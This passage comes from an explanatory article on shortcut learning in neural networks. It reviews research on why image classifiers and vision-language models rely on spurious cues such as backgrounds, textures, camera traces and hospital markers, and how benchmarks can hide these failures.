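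Puli and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the margins. A perfect cue can give every example the same margin, but a mixture of background and noise generally can't. They proved that in their task, a linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples must use the shape alone, provided it has fewer weights than examples. They also trained image networks with four modified losses that discourage very large margins. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 70.8% with ordinary training and between 75.9% and 80.5% with the modified losses. On the celebrity photographs, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%.

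Each average comes from only two training runs, and the result of ordinary training on the celebrity photographs varied a lot between runs. The improvement was larger, from 57.5% to at least 70.3%, when the researchers chose the training settings without using group labels. Margins therefore seem to matter in real networks too, though networks trained with the modified losses still misclassified roughly a fifth of the worst group.

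Even with ordinary cross-entropy and the same photographs and labels, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity dataset varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (which pushes weights towards zero).

### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in the training set, and its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The multiplier of 10 in the linear task changes the background's availability without changing its predictivity.

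The researchers generated examples from two hidden measurements, a core cue and a shortcut cue, so that they could vary predictivity and amplification independently. They set each cue's predictivity by choosing how far apart the two classes lay on that measurement. They then spread both measurements over a list of 100 numbers, multiplying each measurement by its own amplification factor. In every setting, the core cue alone gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was never more predictive than the core cue, but its amplification could be many times greater.

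Because the two cues were correlated, even the best possible rule might use the shortcut somewhat. The researchers therefore calculated that rule and counted only the network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that rule's as bias. When the cues were equally predictive, networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even though it was less predictive, for example when it was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core cue. The bias grew with the number of layers.

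For a simplified network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derive how the two properties trade off. Let $a$ be a cue's amplification and $\mu$ the distance from the class boundary to the centre of either class, measured in standard deviations. With *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has 1.04. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the less accurate cue once that cue's amplification is about 24% greater. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, so the 24% is not a prediction about any real network.

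In the same derivation, a linear network has no such bias, and the linear networks in the experiments had little. This seems to contradict the findings of Puli and colleagues, who also used a linear classifier. The results probably differ because no linear rule could classify all of Hermann and colleagues' training examples correctly. In that case, the loss is lowest at particular finite weights, and multiplying a cue by 10 divides its best weight by 10. When a linear rule fits every example, the loss has no such minimum, training favours small weights, and the size of the cue matters.

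The availability of a visual cue depends partly on how many pixels it occupies. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, on images that each contained a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape acting as a cue. The network favoured the larger shape, sometimes even when the smaller one was more predictive. In photographs of animals, the background usually covers more pixels than the animal does.

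They also trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for the best possible rule. It would be circular to infer from this alone that the background was more available, because availability is supposed to explain the reliance, so they also changed the pictures directly. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted. This is independent evidence that the background's size and colour contributed.

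### Simplicity bias

Two cues that cover the same number of pixels can require rules of different complexity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. If cows have positive values on some measurement and camels have negative ones, one straight cut is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the classifier needs four cuts. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simpler rules.

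The researchers built data sets in which any one measurement could predict the label perfectly, but one needed only a single cut to separate the classes while each of the others needed four. To find out which measurements a trained network used, they shuffled some of them between examples, which broke their connection to the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple measurement, and was essentially unchanged when they shuffled all the complex ones together.

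Networks showed the same preference in a task made from real images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. The networks relied entirely on the digit. Training several networks and combining their answers did not help, presumably because they all had the same bias.

In another version, the simple measurement was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could be at most 95% accurate. A rule based on any complex measurement could be 100% accurate, but the networks still used only the simple one. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on new data from the training source, where people usually think it helps by preventing memorisation.

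Shah and colleagues proved that the bias occurs in a simple network with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition and proof for such networks. It is less clear how far the extreme form of the bias carries over to photographs. The Waterbirds network, for example, made some use of the bird.

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes what a network learns early in training but does not explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive cue later. Simplicity also can't explain their own result, because both cues in their task are equally simple, each needing only one cut.

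### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation* is one explanation for why the network doesn't catch up later. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. The mechanism is the same as in the slowdown described earlier. Once the network can classify a picture correctly from its background, that picture leaves little error to correct. With cross-entropy, the correction from each picture equals one minus the probability given to the correct label, so the correction at 0.99 is a fiftieth of what it was at 0.5.

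Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect with points on a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents. When a straight line could not quite separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then moved the crescents apart, leaving a gap of 0.1 that a straight line could pass through. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, and a different optimiser or architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

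They also proved a version of this for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their parameters. If two features are coupled in training, strengthening the dominant one reduces the network's final response to the other. Based on this result, they proposed *spectral decoupling*, which adds a penalty on the square of the network's output. The penalty stops the first feature from driving the loss almost to zero by itself. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary again.

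Puli and colleagues point out that a key assumption of this theory fails in their linear task, yet spectral decoupling still works there. They attribute its success to more equal margins. Spectral decoupling was the one of their four modified losses that reached 80.5% on Waterbirds. Both theories predict that penalising large outputs will help, so we can't tell from the improvement on real pictures which of them is right.

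### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about cue preference in image networks is that they rely on texture where people rely on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested this with *cue-conflict* images, made by a program that repaints one picture with the surface texture of another. Given a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet assigned 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. People mostly identified such images by shape.

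Texture is more available to a network than shape. As Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) explains, far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than lie on its outline, and a network's first layers detect small local patterns. But ResNet-50 can also learn to classify by shape, as it did when Geirhos and Michaelis trained it on a version of ImageNet repainted in other styles.

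Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the repainted surfaces also contained colours and fragments of outline, and that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so the texture took up more of the image. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

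They instead weakened one kind of cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They cut pictures into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, using large tiles to disrupt the overall shape and small ones to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed pictures to reduce texture and converted them to grey to remove colour. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

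| | Large tiles shuffled | Small tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with text) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks depend mainly on local shape. The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks, because the manipulations were not equally strong. The researchers found that smoothing of this kind left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling small tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet. Comparisons within a column are safer, and there the basic ResNet-50's performance dropped far more than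 people's did when local shape was disrupted.

The disagreement is also partly about how to define texture and shape. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that texture can be thought of as "shape at a fine scale". On that view, a patch of fur and a fragment of an ear differ mainly in size. Both experiments are consistent with a network that relies on small details and makes little use of the whole outline.

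A September 2026 study in *iScience* directly tested the whole outline as a cue. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were plain black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its usual outline. No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes.

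The researchers then filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "nematode". These answers are understandable, since the pictures did consist of crosses and all three are ImageNet classes. The silhouettes are better evidence of a weakness with outlines, because they contain no competing pattern. Networks trained on pictures and text generally came closer to people, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone. This qualifies CLIP's near-human scores in the table, which came from photographs with most of their usual cues intact.

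*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On pictures that combined one object's outline with another's texture, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials when asked to judge by shape, and the texture in 56% when asked to judge by texture. People and networks did different tasks, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the networks chose shape slightly more often than texture, and their main problem was often recognising neither.

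### Separating the learned rule from the objective

In the linear task, we can write down both the rule that the objective favours and the rule that training produced. With unlimited data, the objective favours shape alone, but training on 1,000 examples produced a rule that used the shortcut. The objective therefore did not require the shortcut, though the loss still contributed to it. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins indefinitely, and gradient descent reaches them with small weights. Puli and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the loss and keeping gradient descent, so the preference arises from the combination of cross-entropy and gradient descent.

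The evidence on texture separates the learned function from the objective less clearly, because none of these experiments established that shape predicts ImageNet's labels better than texture does. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, for which fur is useful evidence, so a network that responds to fur may simply have learned a cue that helps predict the labels. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 depended more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on medical images, so the same architecture learns to use different cues from different data.

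Changing the training while keeping the network design also made a large difference. The modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's score on images with small tiles shuffled from 27.6% to 61.8%. But such recipes change the optimisation and also alter the training images, for instance by blanking out parts of them, and some of those alterations resemble the test. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of network design and training.

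Earlier studies found information about shape in a network's deeper layers even when its final answers did not consistently depend on it. Such a network has extracted the core feature, and the fault lies in how much weight its final decision gives that feature. To discover this, engineers would have to examine the trained network or test it on pictures in which the cues conflict. The training pictures and the loss alone would not be enough.

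## Unintended cues found in photographs and medical images

To test whether a trained network relies on a cue, researchers have to separate the cue from the object it usually appears with. They can edit the cue out of a picture, compare groups of pictures that already differ in it, or look for pictures that contain the cue but not the object. Each test misses something, so they can give different results for the same network.

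### How to test for reliance on a cue

The most direct test is to change only the cue and see whether the prediction changes. If the probability of "cow" drops when the pasture is replaced with sand and nothing else changes, the pasture caused the drop. Keeping everything else the same is hard. If a grey rectangle covers the grass, the network may react to the rectangle rather than to the missing grass. Kang and colleagues call this problem *missingness bias*. Hiding the object is no easier. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a mask cut along an object's outline still shows its shape, while a rectangular mask can hide much of the picture. The method also needs pairs of pictures that differ only in the cue. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a test built from such pairs, notes that its analysis doesn't carry over directly to datasets without them.

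Comparing groups, as worst-group accuracy does, requires no editing, but somebody has to label every picture for the suspected cue. The number of groups also doubles with each extra yes-or-no cue. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses a dataset called UrbanCars, in which both the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are correlated with the type of car. Two types of car and two cues make eight groups, and ten cues would make 2,048. Groups may also differ in ways other than the cue. If photographers stood further away from the cows on beaches, low accuracy on those pictures might be due to the distance.

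A picture that contains the cue but not the object can show that the cue is enough to produce the label. It can be an ordinary photograph, with no editing marks to affect the network's output. But this test misses cues that affect the label only when the object is present, and it doesn't work for cues such as fur that are part of the object. ImageNet classifiers also have to divide their probability among 1,000 classes even when none of them is right, so a wrong label given with low confidence means little.

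Many engineers start with a heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced the classifier's answer. Kang and colleagues cite studies in which some heat-map methods gave plausible results even for networks with random parameters. A heat map can suggest a cue to test, but it's weak evidence by itself.

### Bird feeders, graffiti and koalas without koalas

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that are enough to trigger a label. For each class, they took the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 computes just before its final output and used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most among the training pictures. One combination for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which were clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird pictures.

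For each combination, a program started from a plain grey image and altered it to strengthen the response, much as Mordvintsev and colleagues had done for dumbbells. For ten combinations per class, a researcher then looked at the generated image and the five training pictures that produced the strongest response. If all six mainly showed something other than the class, the researcher marked the combination as spurious. The whole search took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

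The team then searched nine million web photographs for ones that showed the cue but not the object. Four networks of different designs labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", graffiti without trains "freight car", and eucalyptus without koalas "koala". They also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", which is stronger evidence because "bee" is an ImageNet class and the networks could have given the right answer.

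An earlier survey used looser criteria and counted more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes. The survey also tested the effect of adding noise to the supposedly spurious parts of pictures and to the core parts, but according to Neuhaus and colleagues, this did not significantly change how well networks classified the pictures. So it remained unclear whether the cues could trigger a label by themselves.

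To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 cue-only photographs for each of 100 features. They scored each network by its AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that the network gives a class a higher probability on a random picture of the real object than on a random picture of the cue alone. A network that ignored the cue should score close to 1, while guessing would score 0.5.

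| Network | Trained on ImageNet only | First trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is larger and has many more classes, including bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags. Once "bird feeder" is a label, calling a feeder a hummingbird raises the loss. The improvement therefore supports the researchers' view that the cues come mainly from the training set. They also argue for this view on the grounds that many different networks share the same cues, but that argument is weaker. They kept only photographs that at least two of four ImageNet networks misclassified, so this selection produced some of the agreement. Networks can also share cues because they have the same inductive bias, not only because they were trained on the same dataset.

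Training matters too, even when the pictures stay the same. Kang and colleagues studied *vision transformers*, networks that cut a picture into tiles and process the tiles as a sequence. Such a network can work with a tile missing, so the researchers could remove one without painting anything in its place. They took pictures that the network classified correctly, removed each of the 196 tiles in turn, and recorded how far the probability of the correct label dropped. They then compared tiles inside a box drawn around the object with tiles outside it, using two ratios:

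$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average drop outside the box}}{\text{average drop inside the box}} \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest drop outside the box}}{\text{largest drop inside the box}}$$

The second ratio can reveal a small cue that averaging hides in the first. Suppose the box covers 49 tiles, and removing one of them lowers the probability by 0.002 on average and 0.02 at most. Outside the box, removing a tile with a watermark lowers the probability by 0.05, and removing any of the other 146 tiles lowers it by 0.0001. The ratio of the average drops is about 0.2, which suggests that the network relies on the object, but the ratio of the largest drops is 2.5.

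Kang and colleagues found that vision transformers with the same design relied on tiles outside the box to very different degrees, depending on how they were trained. In some classes, though, many pictures had high ratios for several networks, which suggests a problem in the pictures. The method can miss a cue that covers several tiles, because the remaining tiles may keep the probability high when one is removed. It also counts everything inside the box as the object, including a watermark printed across it.

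### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible to people. A *vision encoder* is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Earlier work found that these numbers contain traces of how the picture was taken and saved, such as the camera make and the amount of JPEG compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) traced this to the training data. Among about 40 million web pictures that still carried their camera settings, those with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. Exposure times also differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

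To test whether correlations in the data caused the sensitivity, the researchers created stronger ones. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and saved a chosen share of its pictures with that setting. The larger the share, the better the trained networks could detect compression, and the more compression interfered with recognising objects. The networks also became better at detecting camera make, although the researchers had only changed the compression.

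As the correlation grew strong, accuracy dropped on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures saved with the same class-by-class settings as the training pictures. An engineer who had split such a collection at random would have seen only the rise and concluded that the network was improving.

The researchers found a similar pattern with camera settings. They made three sets of 6.4 million captioned web pictures, in which the link between topic and camera settings was weaker than usual, unchanged, or stronger, and trained an encoder on each. They then gave each encoder a picture and tested whether it could find another of the same subject taken with a different type of camera. An encoder unaffected by camera type would do equally well whether or not the wrong candidates were taken with the same type of camera as the first picture. The encoder trained on the set with the strongest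 link was the most affected by this difference, and it was also the worst at recognising content.

Stojnić and colleagues found that networks were more sensitive to these traces when trained on ImageNet-21k than on ordinary ImageNet, and that compression was slightly more closely tied to class in the larger collection. Neuhaus and colleagues, by contrast, had found that training on ImageNet-21k made networks less dependent on visible cues. A larger collection can therefore reduce reliance on a visible cue, for example by giving bird feeders their own label, and still strengthen an invisible one. The two collections differ in many other ways, so the experiments in which the researchers controlled the correlation are better evidence of its effect.

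### Models that answer questions about pictures

Large vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. Their training data are too large for anyone to list the correlations in them, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possible results of a spurious cue, and human reviewers agreed on 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

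The researchers then used an image generator to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it for each remaining question. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 kinds of correlation, each with one real picture and ten synthetic pictures that contain the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. The table gives the scores of five of the 15 models tested.

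| Model | Real pictures | Synthetic pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model scored above 35.0% on the real pictures, which is worse than guessing. The low scores are less surprising given that the researchers included only real pictures that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o therefore came last, and models with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes. The synthetic pictures are a fairer test because nobody chose them individually for difficulty, but the researchers still chose the questions based on the cue's effect. With ten pictures in each set, a 30-point difference is only three pictures, so a few questions may have passed by chance.

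The scores measure how models do on questions chosen to mislead them, not how often cues mislead them in general. Reviewers attributed fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's errors to a spurious cue. That figure is probably too low, because GPT-4o first screened its own errors.

Telling models to describe any misleading features before answering raised GPT-4o's score on the real pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%. These models could evidently extract some of the relevant evidence but didn't use it by default.

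Further training on synthetic examples helped much more. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on real pictures with kinds of correlation it had not been trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid shortcuts in general. But it lost about 14 points on ordinary questions, and a Llama model with a similar gain lost about 17. The tempting answer was wrong in every training example, so the models may partly have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is a bad rule for ordinary questions.

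The position of the correct answers may also have helped. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) noted in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that option B is correct for more than 60% of the SpuriVerse questions. A model that learned to prefer B could improve without looking at the pictures, although this alone would not get it to 78.4%. Ye and colleagues shuffled the options before their own tests. Qwen2.5-VL 7B then scored 37.5%, or 47.4% when it reasoned step by step. The score rose to 53.8% when a separate language model, which couldn't access the picture, asked Qwen simple factual questions about it and worked out the answer.

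All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so we can't infer from their scores how a current model would do. Results from 2026 come mostly from small models and other tests. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested small models such as Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on benchmarks including MM-SpuBench, in which models pick the feature that really identifies an object. Misleading backgrounds still caused mistakes, though further training reduced them.

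*Causal-HalBench* (2025) changed only the context around objects and found that this affected nearly every model it tested. Some recent models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, did better than older ones on general tests but could be markedly more susceptible to misleading context.

High scores on general tests of visual understanding may not depend on the pictures. The Decoder, a news site, reported on a 2026 study in which Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 took six such tests without any pictures and still reached, on average, 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. Lucky guesses probably account for some of this, but the models could also use general knowledge and patterns in the wording of the questions. If a model can answer most of a test's questions without the pictures, the test can't show whether the model uses the right part of a picture.

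### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

A patient's hospital can predict the diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners used on inpatients, and its positive labels included cases in which the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

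A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it.

Knowing the hospital is enough for a high AUC on the combined test. Suppose a rule ignores the patient's lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH, so in a random pair of one pneumonia X-ray and one other X-ray, the rule scores the pneumonia case higher about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and the rule does no better than chance. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

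The network's results within each hospital suggest that it was doing something similar. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, far below the 0.931 for the two combined. Its AUC in Indiana, 0.815, was higher than either. So the drop in Indiana doesn't have to mean that the network was worse at recognising pneumonia there. It may only have lost the advantage it got from identifying which of two very different hospitals an X-ray came from.

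A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but cropping it out would have left others. In a sample of NIH X-rays, on average 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

A network that can detect the hospital may not use it to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether networks do, Zech and colleagues trained them on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

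| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the two hospitals they had been trained on. This is good evidence that using the cue improved performance on that data and that the networks used it. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

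Using a single hospital's X-rays doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

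Testing at another hospital can also fail to reveal a cue that is common to all hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. A network that relies on the tube may do well at every hospital where doctors use tubes, but it will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues raised this as a risk. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which a network used the tube as a cue.

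### Cancer mutations and tumour grade

In the cancer studies, the cue is part of the disease. Pathologists examine thin slices of tumour under a microscope and give the tumour a *grade* based on how abnormal the tissue looks. To choose a treatment, doctors often also need molecular tests for *biomarkers*, such as mutations in a particular gene. Several groups have trained networks to predict these biomarkers from the microscope images, which would be faster and cheaper than molecular testing.

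Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such networks in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, using images from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or womb cancer. The University of Warwick's announcement of the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, gives scores of just over 80% for the networks on some tasks and around 75% for tumour grade alone. On those tasks, the networks scored only about five points higher than tumour grade, which pathologists already measure.

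The researchers then compared patients who matched on the suspected cue. A network that detects a mutation directly should still do so among patients whose tumours all have the same grade, but one that mainly detects grade should do much worse, because grade no longer separates the patients. Performance often dropped substantially within such groups. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports drops when the researchers grouped patients by grade, overall number of mutations, and related biomarkers.

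Some of the decline could be because tumours of the same grade look more alike, which might make them harder to tell apart even for a network that used the right features. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the networks did only slightly better than grade alone, which separately suggests that they had learned little beyond grade.

In bowel cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with *microsatellite instability*, a sign that the tumour can't repair its DNA properly. According to The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, the networks used this link to predict BRAF mutations. The two conditions call for different treatments, so a network that confuses them could score well overall and still lead doctors to choose the wrong drug.

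Microsatellite instability is a real property of the tumour, unlike the metal token on an X-ray, and its link with BRAF may hold at every hospital. It is a spurious cue because the designers want to know about BRAF itself. The same correlation might be useful if they only wanted to decide which patients should get a molecular test first.

### Accuracy on the line

Large comparisons have usually found that networks that do better on ordinary tests also do better on pictures from other sources, although the opposite might be expected if the best networks exploit shortcuts most fully. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted each network's accuracy on pictures from its training source against its accuracy on pictures from a different source. The points lay close to a rising line for versions of ImageNet, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras, regardless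 of the networks' design, training time or amount of training data. The correlation was weaker in a few cases, including some artificially corrupted pictures and a set of tissue slides called Camelyon17.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025, later presented at ICLR 2026) that this pattern mostly reflects the choice of tests. Many of the new sources don't change the spurious cue enough to make relying on it harmful. If so, the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems that engineers can improve accuracy on new sources simply by improving ordinary accuracy.

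The earlier cows and camels, whose shape matched the label 90% of the time and whose background matched it 95% of the time, can illustrate the argument. Suppose a network goes by the background on a fraction $t$ of pictures and by the shape on the rest. Its accuracy on the training source is $0.90 + 0.05t$. If the background matches the label with frequency $q$ in the new source, its accuracy there is $0.90 + (q - 0.90)t$. Networks with different values of $t$ therefore lie on a straight line with slope

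$$\frac{q - 0.90}{0.05}$$

If $q$ is 0.92, the slope is 0.4. A network that uses only the background scores 95% on the first test and 92% on the second, beating the shape network's 90% on both, so an engineer choosing by accuracy would pick the network that ignores the animal. If $q$ is 0.50, the slope is −8 and the background network scores 50% on the second test. The background is spurious in both cases, but the network that relies on it does worse than the shape network on the second test only when $q$ is 0.50.

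Salaudeen and colleagues work out general conditions under which a new source exposes reliance on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier version of their work, states the main condition, which is that the correlation between the cue and the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak. When the conditions hold, the rising line disappears. The team then checked image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of tests, and found that most still had the line. They call these datasets *misspecified*, meaning that the test fails to measure what researchers want it to measure; the term does not refer to the training objective.

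This would also explain why, in such comparisons, ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed to ignore spurious cues. If a cue still helps in the new source, ignoring it lowers accuracy.

The argument shows that a rising line is not evidence that networks ignore spurious cues. It doesn't show how often harmful shifts happen in practice. Miller and colleagues' datasets include real changes of place and time, and cues may often remain useful across such changes.

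A second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), addresses this possibility by searching test sets for groups of pictures on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The researchers found such groups in widely used datasets and report that a group sometimes made up over half of the test set. A deliberate search will always find some pictures like this, such as mislabelled ones, since a better network is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. But wrong labels are unlikely to account for half of a test set, and the researchers say that the pictures in each group have related content.

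Other experiments, reported in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), deliberately produced the reversal by adding wrong labels to coloured digits and satellite images. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher accuracy under the shift when few labels were wrong, but lower accuracy when many were wrong and the networks had trained long enough to memorise them. Stopping training earlier restored the usual positive relationship.

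Engineers sometimes use the line to predict how accurate networks will be on new, unlabelled pictures. They measure how often pairs of networks give the same answer, because agreement normally rises and falls with accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a spurious correlation bends the line into a crescent and that agreement then lies above accuracy. Networks that share a shortcut agree even when they are wrong, so engineers will overestimate accuracy in the cases where they most need a warning.

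A better test needs a source in which the cue changes, but averaging its results with those from other sources can hide the failure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives the example of Colored MNIST, where standard methods do badly only in the setting that reverses the link between colour and label. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events that changed real-world correlations, such as a pandemic. For collapsed lungs, X-rays from ten more hospitals would be less useful than X-rays taken at one hospital before doctors inserted the tube.

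## How adversarial patches and stickers work

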